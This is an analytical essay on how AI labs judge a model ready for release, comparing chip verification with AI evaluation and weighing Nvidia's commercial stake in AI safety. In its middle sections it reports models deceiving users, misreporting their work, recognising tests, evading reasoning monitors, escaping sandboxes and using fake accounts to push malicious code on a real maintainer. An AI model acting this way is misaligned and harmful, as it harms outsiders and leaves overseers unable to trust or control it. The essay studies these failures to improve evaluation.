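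Anthropic had a more concrete reason for holding a model back in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make it generally available. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Broadcom, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had an equally powerful tool. This was more a restricted release than a refusal to release, and the head start could last only until another developer built something comparable. By early summer Anthropic had newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the government, not Anthropic, decided to suspend those under export controls.

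The clearest recent case came on September 28, five days after the Klein interview, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also failed to follow instructions in internal tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). These faults undermined the model's main purpose, since people had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

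This is good evidence for Huang's view. A leading lab, in the middle of a race, found a model inadequate and held it back without a new law or an agreement with its rivals. But OpenAI probably lost much less by waiting than the 6 in the example. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so its customers had little reason to leave. A company whose best model was a year old, or that faced a year's wait, would have a harder decision.

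Jain also went further than the hold-back rule, saying OpenAI wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it". That was about the least OpenAI could say after the summer's break-in, but it is the right standard for a model that deceives people, because the company's own staff are the first people it could deceive.

The successor came out seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers the safety of GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol, and has a separate section on the use of both models inside the company. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for customers' "hardest projects".

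The results don't make clear how much the delay achieved. According to the summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely and already thought GPT-6 Astra was badly aligned, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

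Those comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, not with the model OpenAI withheld. GPT-6.2 may well be a great improvement on GPT-6.1. OpenAI also tightened its safeguards for the launch and openly acknowledged the weaknesses. But the company set the standard, ran most of the tests and decided when a model had passed, and customers had to trust its judgment that seven weeks had been long enough.

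## How would anyone know that an AI product is ready?

Chip designers also have to judge whether a design is ready before they send it to the factory, and Huang thinks AI labs should learn from how they do it. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification and 20 percent into design. In the chip industry, verification means checking before manufacture that a design meets its specification. He said most labs put 80 percent into making their models more capable. He expects that balance to flip and thinks the compute used for evaluation could grow tenfold, according to Dina.

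### Checking the 80/20 claim

Nvidia reports its research and development spending as a single total, so outsiders cannot confirm its 80 percent. The nearest independent evidence is a survey of chip engineers by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which summarises the latest edition, puts verification at roughly half of project time across 604 participants. Siemens sells verification software, so it has little reason to understate the figure. Nvidia's chips are much harder to check than most, and the survey measures time rather than effort, so Huang's figure may well be right for Nvidia, but it doesn't look typical of the industry.

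The figures for the labs are worse. Huang leaves them 20 percent for safety evaluation, according to Wallstreetcn, and even that may be too generous. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024 sources told Fortune that the company had never delivered it. That compute was for research rather than evaluation, but the episode suggests that 20 percent was a lot to ask.

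Huang's explanation for the imbalance is fairly kind to the labs. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese write-up of the interview, reports him as saying that they began as research organisations that had to make AI useful at all, and are only now becoming engineering companies.

His two forecasts also imply much more hardware, if both refer to compute. Suppose a lab has 100 units and uses 80 for capability and 20 for evaluation. Flipping the ratio within that budget would cut capability work to a quarter of its current level, which no lab is likely to choose. If evaluation instead grows tenfold, to 200 units, and makes up 80 percent of the total, the lab needs 250 units and has 50 for capability, still fewer than the original 80.

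### How engineers check a chip

Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do. Designers turn it into code that describes the circuits. Other engineers write tests from the same specification and run them on a simulation of the design. Companies separate the two jobs because a designer who misread the specification would probably repeat the mistake in the tests.

Simulation can't cover every case. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and a computer trying a billion pairs a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. Engineers therefore generate random tests, steer them towards awkward cases and record which situations they have covered. They also use formal verification to prove mathematically that selected properties hold for every possible input, for example that two parts of the chip can never write to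 the same place at once. Finally, they run real software on an emulator, hardware that imitates the unfinished chip.

The foundry then makes the first prototypes, known as first silicon. Engineers test them in a lab, find errors the earlier checks missed, correct the design and order a new production run, called a respin. At the most advanced foundries, a respin can cost tens of millions of dollars and take months.

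Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that only 5 percent of respondents outside the reprogrammable-chip business had success with first silicon, meaning the first manufactured version of the chip needed no redesign. That was down from 14.4 percent in 2024. For years before that, the rate had stayed between 30 and 33 percent, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, but Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the comparison with that earlier rate is shaky. The 2026 figure comes from a group of 320, so 5 percent is about 16 people, and more respondents now work on processors and AI accelerators. Siemens does not claim to know the cause of the decline.

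So chip engineers rarely get a design right the first time, despite all their verification. Their customers seldom notice, because a faulty prototype on a bench can do little harm beyond delaying the schedule. An AI prototype can harm outsiders before it is released, as OpenAI's research prototype did when it broke into another company.

Faults also get past bench testing. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product can fail once everything interacts in real use, even if each part of the chip is correct, its proofs pass and its software starts up normally.

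The best-known escape was much simpler. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, was doing calculations with prime numbers when he noticed his Pentium processor had got a division wrong. Intel had left five entries out of a table the chip used for dividing, so about one in nine billion random divisions came out slightly off. Intel had found the fault itself earlier that year and kept selling the chip. It said an ordinary user would meet the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a rival processor, put it at once every 24 days and stopped shipping its Pentium computers. In December Intel offered a replacement to anyone who wanted one and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

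Both companies were describing the same five missing entries, but they disagreed about how people use a computer. Division at least has a right answer, so Nicely could prove that the chip was wrong. Intel was skilled at verification, yet it kept selling a chip that it knew was faulty.

### How evaluators test a model

Evaluators begin by choosing which abilities and behaviours matter and writing tasks to test them. Then they try to find out the most the model can do by giving it tools and many attempts, and often by removing its safeguards, since a poor result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Automatic graders, other models or people score the results. Finally, someone at the developer compares the results with whatever standard the company has set and decides whether to release the model.

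In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had trouble at several of these stages. It had given several models a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs using Anthropic's Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges. In the worst run the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm.

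The test was partly to blame. AISI had misconfigured it, leaving no apparent solution. It had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people, an omission a chip engineer would call a gap in the specification. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as explaining that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training.

Bad behaviour can also go unnoticed in the records for months. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models after searching about 141,000 of its own transcripts. It had overlooked a batch that contained a fourth, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

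### What the UK institute found in October

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the AISI incident in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real person. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers added to Mythos 5's summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

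After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits in place. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking a model whether it understands the rules is evidently a poor test of whether it will follow them halfway through a long task.

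Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, but its evidence didn't support this. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant. All the invalid arguments the researchers found were for carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning. It is a problem for monitors that read a model's reasoning, because the reasoning makes the attack look acceptable.

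The institute also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. The other six did so in 8 percent or fewer, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never did.

Those two zeros are not equally reassuring. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might go further where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope, which is what its developer would want. But the newer Claude models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. The institute and Anthropic disagree about this, according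 to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89 percent of runs, its output correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it treated everything as fake, in which case 32 percent overestimates how often it would attack on the open internet.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that models could not reliably tell from real use. AISI ran them on three Anthropic models from 2025 and found no sabotage of research. It warned, though, that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, which its method might miss. The October 2026 findings are also limited, since they cover only cybersecurity challenges and depend heavily on the models' written reasoning.

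### How far the comparison with chips goes

Huang is right that labs could borrow some habits from chip companies, such as using separate testers. AI is in some ways ahead on this, because a chip's verification team usually works for the company that designed the chip, whereas AISI answers to a government.

Chip companies also have reason to check early because a late mistake means a respin or, as Intel learned, a recall. Labs don't usually face such costs. Unless they have published the weights, they can often add a safeguard within hours, so they are tempted to release now and repair later. Retraining takes longer, as the wait for GPT-6.2 suggests. If Nvidia's 80 percent reflects what mistakes cost it, urging labs to adopt the same ratio won't achieve much until their mistakes cost them more.

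Somebody also needs the authority to stop a release. OpenAI used that authority in September, but Intel did not use it when it faced a better-understood fault.

A chip can be checked against a specification, but no document gives the correct response to everything a person might ask an AI model, and the same request can be harmless from one user and dangerous from another. Chips also have far too many possible inputs to test individually, but a proof can cover them all. Nobody can yet write "does not deceive its user" as a mathematical property, let alone prove that a large model has it.

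A chip also doesn't behave differently because an engineer is watching, but some cars have been programmed to. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor the model in real use, which can happen only after somebody has decided to release it.

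### What "ready" would have to mean

More compute for evaluation would help. Suppose a model does something forbidden with probability *p* on each run. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5 percent once *n* reaches about 3/*p*. So 300 clean runs can rule out a rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but ruling out a rate above one in a million takes 3 million. Ten times the compute allows roughly ten times as many runs, which can rule out rates about a tenth as high. This assumes that the test runs resemble real ones, and a model that recognises tests could pass any number of them and still do the forbidden thing in real use.

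A usable standard would have to name exactly what it covers, including the model version, tools, safeguards and users. A test result for the model alone does not describe the product, as OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face break-in showed. Internal use needs a separate decision before staff give the model access to real systems.

The standard would also list what the model must not do and set a maximum rate for each item before testing starts, so that nobody can change the limit to fit the result. Testers would report how often the model suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour should count for less when the model suspects a test.

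Outside testers, including any auditors hired under the Accord, would need access to the model and its full reasoning, because AISI could not have found most of what it did from a developer's paperwork. A named person whose pay does not depend on the launch should be able to block it. Since no test can settle whether a product is ready, the developer would have to say before release what it will monitor afterward and what would make it withdraw the product.

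Suppose such a standard allowed attacks on outsiders in at most 1 percent of runs without safeguards. Mythos 5 would fail by a wide margin. GPT-6 Astra would fail too, unless OpenAI could show that it behaves better when it believes its surroundings are real. Opus 5.5 would meet the limit, but an honest assessor would have to record that the reason for its low attack rate is unknown. The assessor would then have to approve it only for work where someone could catch and stop an attack.

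## How do sales growth and safety caution pull against each other?

If labs approved their agents only for work that someone could supervise, they would sell less agent work and eventually need fewer chips. Nvidia therefore has a financial reason to want AI to grow quickly, and Huang made his remarks about safety while running the company as its sales were growing quickly.

### What a slowdown would cost

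Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, about 93 percent of the revenue. AMD is much smaller but sells to many of the same buyers. Its third-quarter revenue was $13.38 billion, including $8.5 billion from data centres, according to Ehsan (2026), in *AMD’s Lisa Su Says the Market Is Being “Short-Sighted” About AI*.

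A 10 percent fall in data centre sales would therefore cost Nvidia about $10.8 billion in revenue a quarter. The effect on profit depends on whether its costs fall too. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for production, and its operating income for the quarter was $77.5 billion. If production costs fell in line with sales, operating income would drop by about $8 billion, or 10 percent. If Nvidia had to pay for the components anyway, operating income would drop by the full $10.8 billion, or 14 percent. At AMD, the same fall would cut revenue by $850 million, or about 6 percent.

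Nvidia might well have to pay for many of the components. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Production cost Nvidia roughly $29 billion that quarter, and at that rate it would take more than three years to use up the commitments. Nvidia expects to use them up much faster as it grows, and suppliers may let it postpone some orders, but it has already bet heavily on its customers continuing to expand.

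A slowdown would probably reduce Nvidia's growth before it reduced its sales. The company forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter and growth of about 75 percent in the next fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That implies revenue of about $424 billion this year and $740 billion next year. If a slowdown halved the growth rate, next year's revenue would still be a record, at about $580 billion, but investors would see it fall nearly $160 billion below the forecast.

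Some safety measures would reduce Nvidia's sales sooner than others. When OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August, the chips were already in data centres, and OpenAI could use them for other work. Nvidia would lose revenue only if OpenAI or its cloud operators later ordered fewer chips. A cap on the compute a lab may use would reduce orders more directly. So would a ban on new data centres, because customers would have nowhere to put more chips.

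### A few large customers

EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports that three direct customers supplied 16, 15 and 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its fiscal year. Together that is 44 percent, or about $78 billion. If one of the three halved its orders, Nvidia would lose 6.5 to 8 percent of its revenue. Nvidia doesn't name them, and direct customers are often manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these three may not decide how many chips to buy.

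Nvidia also divides its data centre sales by type of buyer. In the latest quarter, the largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion worth, a little over half. Smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought the remaining $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The largest companies are also the main customers of smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Some of the $47.5 billion may therefore depend on their demand too, which would make Nvidia's sales less diversified than they appear.

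AMD's forecast that revenue will grow more than 80 percent in 2027 also depends on a few companies' plans. The lead customers for its new Helios systems are Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AMD's inventory has jumped 35 percent, which Ehsan considers risky if orders slip.

### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

In September 2025 Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems, but the two companies settled on $30 billion in February 2026. In November 2025 Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips.

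Nvidia's whole investment portfolio grew from $35 billion in January to $94 billion on July 26 (Nvidia, 2026). The July total included $42.8 billion of publicly traded shares and $51.2 billion of securities that it cannot easily sell, mostly stakes in private companies. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on equity in those six months, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. Gains on its holdings came to $23.7 billion, about a sixth of its profit before tax. These totals also cover companies that don't develop AI models.

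Critics call the arrangement circular, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026) links to an opinion piece about "the circular money machine behind the AI boom". Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab spends it renting compute from a cloud operator, which spends $6 billion of that on Nvidia chips. Nvidia then reports $6 billion in sales and about $4.5 billion in gross profit, and it still owns its shares in the lab. The lab does use the chips, but Nvidia's own money paid for them, and the sales might disappear if Nvidia stopped investing.

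In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds. It said these included AI model makers that buy its products directly or through cloud operators, and that some of the young companies might never make a profit.

Direct investment cannot explain most of Nvidia's sales, though. Even if all of the $42.4 billion had come back as orders, it would have made up less than a quarter of the $178 billion of revenue in those six months.

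Nvidia's guarantees are harder to measure because they help customers spend other people's money. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's leases on a group of data centres in Ohio. The guarantees take effect in phases, the first probably in fiscal 2029, and shrink as OpenAI pays its rent. Jon Peddie Research reports that Nvidia estimates each generation of its equipment on the site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. In some other deals, Nvidia has promised to buy computing capacity that its cloud partners cannot sell, according to Hudson Labs.

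GraphicSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* concludes that these deals secure customers, power and demand but leave Nvidia more exposed if the other side cannot pay. They also make a lab's caution more expensive for Nvidia. If OpenAI slowed down, Nvidia could sell fewer chips, lose money on its OpenAI shares and have to cover some of OpenAI's rent. But the rent guarantees run for 20 years, so Nvidia also has a lasting interest in OpenAI avoiding a ruinous disaster.

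AMD has a similar arrangement, except that the customer may become a part-owner of the supplier. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages, as OpenAI installs AMD chips and AMD's share price rises.

### The purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia is the buyer in the Hugging Face acquisition mentioned in coverage of Huang's interview with Klein. TechSpot described Nvidia as the owner, but that may have been premature. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's results in November still referred to an announced agreement to acquire the company.

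The deal could make Nvidia more careful because it gives the company an interest on both sides of the summer's break-in. Until now, others have mostly paid when a lab contained an agent badly, but once Nvidia owns Hugging Face, it will pay for any further break-in there.

The purchase gives Nvidia another reason to oppose limits on open models. Hugging Face needs developers to publish models on its site, and many people who download them run them on Nvidia chips. A rule that delayed open releases until outside testers approved them would hurt both businesses. Huang may be right about the benefits of open models, but he praised them as the buyer of the best-known site for downloading them.

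### What the companies tell investors

Publicly traded American companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports. In its February 2025 report, Nvidia told investors that controversy over the effects of AI could damage its reputation and expose it to legal liability, and that new AI laws could raise its costs or put it at a disadvantage. It added that if it failed to address concerns about whether it and others use AI responsibly, the public could lose confidence in AI and adopt it more slowly.

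Nvidia's report is far more cautious than Huang was when he called predictions of catastrophe "complete nonsense", but it doesn't contradict him, because it covers lawsuits, regulation and lost sales, while he was talking about the end of humanity. Lawyers write these sections to protect the company from shareholders who might later complain that nobody warned them. The sections therefore list nearly every risk and are weak evidence of what executives expect. Nvidia still acknowledges in writing that misuse by other people could hurt its sales, a risk Huang seldom mentioned when he urged the industry to go faster.

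When the US government began requiring licences for certain chip sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chips, and AMD took one of about $800 million on its MI308. Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from selling data centre processors to China. Both companies have seen a government rule remove a market within days, and no safety rule has yet caused either a comparable loss, so it is not surprising that their executives talk about regulation mainly as a threat to sales.

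Huang usually talked to investors about demand. "Now, compute is revenue," he said in a statement that Nvidia (2026) published with its August results, on the same day that OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face incident. He meant that AI companies could earn money from every chip they obtained. If he is right, a lab that leaves a chip idle for safety loses revenue as well as the money it paid for the chip.

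### Doubling sales and holding products back

Betz reported that Huang's call at the Scottish summit to hold back unsafe products came with a forecast that Nvidia's chip sales would double. Sales had just doubled in a year and would double again in about fifteen months at the 75 percent growth rate Nvidia now expects, so the forecast was not especially bold.

The two statements are compatible because a lab that holds a model back from release usually keeps training and testing it, which still uses chips. Of the main proposals for making AI safer, a rule for holding models back is among the least costly for a chip supplier.

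| Measure | Likely effect on chip sales | Huang's position |
|---|---|---|
| More evaluation and monitoring | Raises them | Wants much more of both |
| Holding back an unready product | Small at first | In favour |
| Common limits on the pace of development | Slows their growth | Has never asked for them |
| Closing labs that cannot contain their experiments | Reduces them | In favour |

The first three rows are roughly what one would expect from a chip seller. In October, Huang told Bloomberg that AI itself could monitor and contain AI, and concluded, "So we should accelerate AI technology" (The Straits Times). Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, points out that Nvidia is building a team to sell this kind of containment, and that customers who trust agents will use more of them, which requires more chips.

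Huang could be sincere and still biased. In July 2025, Nvidia's directors and executive officers held 1.0 billion of its shares, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026). That was about 4 percent of the company, worth roughly $170 billion at the time, and most of it belonged to Huang. Anyone with that much at stake will find it easier to believe that a danger is small, or that the remedy is to buy more of the product. Selection adds to this bias, because someone who thought AI was likely to kill everyone would probably not have spent years selling the hardware for it.

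But a conclusion can be true even when the person stating it benefits from it. Evaluators do need more compute, as the arithmetic of test runs shows, and monitors that read an agent's reasoning are themselves AI models. The remark in the last row is the strongest evidence of Huang's sincerity, because acting on it would reduce Nvidia's sales. Even so, he risked fairly little by making it, since he presumably doesn't expect labs to find containment impossible.

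Chip companies also have a business reason to care about safety, because a serious AI accident could hurt even those that had no part in it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. Rising costs had already cut orders sharply, so the accident was only part of the cause, but every reactor manufacturer suffered, including those that had nothing to do with the plant.

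Nvidia has a real interest in safety, but a smaller one than the public has. As a rough example, suppose more cautious development would cost Nvidia 10 percent of its data centre sales for a year, or about $43 billion at the current rate, while a serious accident would stop those sales completely for a year, costing $430 billion. Caution would then pay for itself only if it made the accident at least 10 percentage points less likely. If it made the accident 2 points less likely, Nvidia would give up $43 billion in sales to avoid an expected loss of $8.6 billion, so shareholders would prefer to take the risk. The public might not, because an accident would also harm people whose losses never appear in Nvidia's accounts.

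### What share prices can show

The conflict is hard to measure from how chip shares moved after the best-known proposal to slow down. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, and the next trading day was the Monday of Trump's phone call to Huang at the All-In Summit. A price move that day could have been a response to either the essay or the call.

The clearest fall in chip stocks came on November 5, two days after Democrats won control of Congress. The main index of American chip companies lost 12.25 percent, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). AMD fell 17 percent, and Nvidia was down almost 9 percent during the day. Nam (2026), in *Fears about an AI crackdown after midterms sparks a $2 trillion rout*, attributes the selling to fear that Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centres.

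Much of that fear, though, was about limits on data centres and had little to do with unsafe models. Texas's governor-elect had promised to halt new data centres, which neighbours dislike for their noise and their use of water and electricity. Reuters' *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress had also called for independent testing of AI systems. A testing requirement alone would probably not have caused such a fall, since testing uses chips.

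The previous day's share price moves are more informative. Shares in Vistra, which generates electricity, fell 14 percent, shares in Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13 percent, and Nvidia fell 3 percent. Gioino notes that shares in some of the largest technology companies, which pay for the data centres, rose. Investors may have thought at first that slower construction would hurt equipment sellers and save the buyers money. But by Thursday the buyers' shares were falling too, after heavy selling in Asia and disappointing earnings from some technology companies, so even this reading is uncertain.

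Lisa Su responded that day that "the market can be short-sighted". AMD had issued its forecast on election day, before anyone knew the result, so the forecast could not address investors' worry. Nvidia raised its growth forecast two weeks after the vote, which suggests its customers had not cut their orders by then.

Share prices also move a lot for other reasons. When Huang resigned a week later, Nvidia's opening fall was larger than the one after the election. The shares opened 12 to 14 percent lower, depending on the news report, and were down about 4 percent by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

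Even if Nvidia's share price clearly fell after a slowdown proposal, the fall would be hard to interpret. Its size depends on how much more likely investors now think a slowdown is, multiplied by how much value they think Nvidia would lose in one. A 9 percent fall could mean investors think a slowdown has become 30 percentage points more likely and would cost Nvidia 30 percent of its value, or that it has become 10 points more likely and would cost 90 percent. In either case, the fall wouldn't show whether slowing down is a good idea, because it reflects the profits investors expect to lose, and most of the harm from an AI accident would be to people who could never get compensation from Nvidia.

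## What could a chip supplier do about an unsafe customer?

A chip company that thinks a customer is reckless can stop selling to it. On October 14, 2026, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Huang in London whether he would do that to an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he said, according to The Straits Times.

He immediately qualified this, saying Nvidia would talk to the customer first. It doesn't run other people's companies, he said, and there is a limit to how far it will judge their use of its technology, which he called "general-purpose". The same processors can train a chatbot or forecast the weather, so Nvidia learns little from a sale about how the buyer will use them. He also thought the current level of concern about AI was unwarranted, and attributed it to young companies going through "growing pains".

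The question was less hypothetical than Huang made it sound. Three weeks earlier he had told Klein that labs unable to contain their experiments would have to close. OpenAI's agents had escaped in July, and Fortune reported on September 26 that they had escaped a sandbox again the previous weekend and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Huang didn't say what a customer would have to do to lose its chips, though he could reasonably argue that a lab that stops on its own doesn't need a supplier to stop it.

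### The buyers Nvidia already turns away

Nvidia already refuses to sell to many companies, though for a reason other than AI safety. In July 2026 the Financial Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia and more than halved the number of customers it would supply there. Reuters said in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* that it could not immediately verify the story.

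Nvidia's list of authorized customers is meant to stop buyers elsewhere in Asia from smuggling restricted chips into China. Nvidia wants to separate genuine businesses from shell companies set up to forward its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Its staff visit customers' data centres, check contracts and interview the people who will use the chips. They have concentrated on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, which had come up most often in two years of smuggling cases, according to Constantin's *Nvidia builds a white list* (2026). Many of the companies that failed were small cloud operators, and they can reapply after making changes.

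Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington. In March, US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The Commerce Department reportedly oversees the new checks and gives them political backing.

Dina is only partly right to see the list as the judgment Huang described, already at work in another form. Nvidia has shown that it can investigate its customers, refuse many of them and let them back in. But its inspectors check who the buyer is and where the chips will go, and export law determines which buyers and destinations are unacceptable, so a careless American lab would pass easily.

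In November Nvidia tightened the system again by requiring cloud operators in Southeast Asia to register with its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, if they want to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reports that the company stopped all shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia later that month. Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply with new US export controls, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

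A halt across four countries affects honest buyers as well as smugglers, but telling them apart requires better records. A Malaysian minister said his country was struggling to enforce the new rules because it lacked proper records of who bought the chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

### What a refusal would involve

Nvidia is badly placed to judge whether a frontier lab is unsafe. It owns shares in several labs and publishes models of its own, so if it stopped selling chips to a lab, the lab would suspect a commercial motive even if there wasn't one. An independent auditor or a government body such as AISI would be more credible.

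Whoever judged whether a customer was unsafe would need evidence, which is easier to find for smuggling than for unsafe development. An inspector can count the processors in a building. In October 2024 TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. But inspecting a data centre wouldn't show whether the model in training is deceptive. Nvidia's monitoring service collects readings such as temperature, power use, faults and how busy each processor is, and these could look much the same for a dangerous model and a harmless one. Evidence of unsafe development would have to come from the lab, its evaluators or a whistleblower. During the Hugging Face break-in, even the victim didn't know whose agents were responsible, so Nvidia could hardly have acted in time.

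A refusal to sell also leaves the customer with the chips it already has. Nvidia could withhold repairs and software updates, but those chips would degrade slowly. Nvidia would have even less direct control over rented chips, because they belong to a cloud operator. It would have to persuade the operator to stop renting to the lab, perhaps by threatening to cut the operator's own supply, but the largest operators are also Nvidia's most valuable customers. And if a refusal ruined OpenAI, Nvidia could have to pay the rent it has guaranteed.

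The lab could also buy from AMD, Google or Amazon. Switching takes time, because engineers have to adapt the lab's software and other suppliers may have few chips to spare. But OpenAI and Anthropic have already arranged to use other companies' chips.

To see how much a refusal would achieve, suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and plans to have 250 in a year. Suppose also that Nvidia was going to supply 90 of the 150 new units (60 percent) and its rivals the other 60.

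| Who refuses | Compute after a year | Share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 250 | 100% |
| Nvidia, and rivals make up half of the missing 90 | 205 | 82% |
| Nvidia, and rivals make up none of it | 160 | 64% |
| Every supplier | 100 | 40% |

Even if every supplier refuses to sell to the lab, it keeps the compute it already has. The longer they refuse, the further it falls behind, and after two years it would have 100 of the 625 units it had planned, or 16 percent. But its existing chips become more useful as researchers find better methods. If those methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year, the lab's 100 units can do after one year what would have taken 200 at the start.

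Refusing to sell a lab new chips restrains its later models more than the one it is already running. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on compute OpenAI already had, so a ban on new chips that morning would not have stopped them. A refusal could even make a lab less safe for a while, because a lab short of compute has to cut something and may choose evaluation, which brings in less money than serving customers.

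Huang told an audience in London that demand would outrun the supply of components for years. In such a shortage, other buyers, possibly the lab's competitors, would soon buy the 90 units Nvidia withheld. Refusing the sale would therefore cost Nvidia little, but it would move compute from one lab to another without slowing the industry as a whole, so the public would benefit only if the new owners were more careful.

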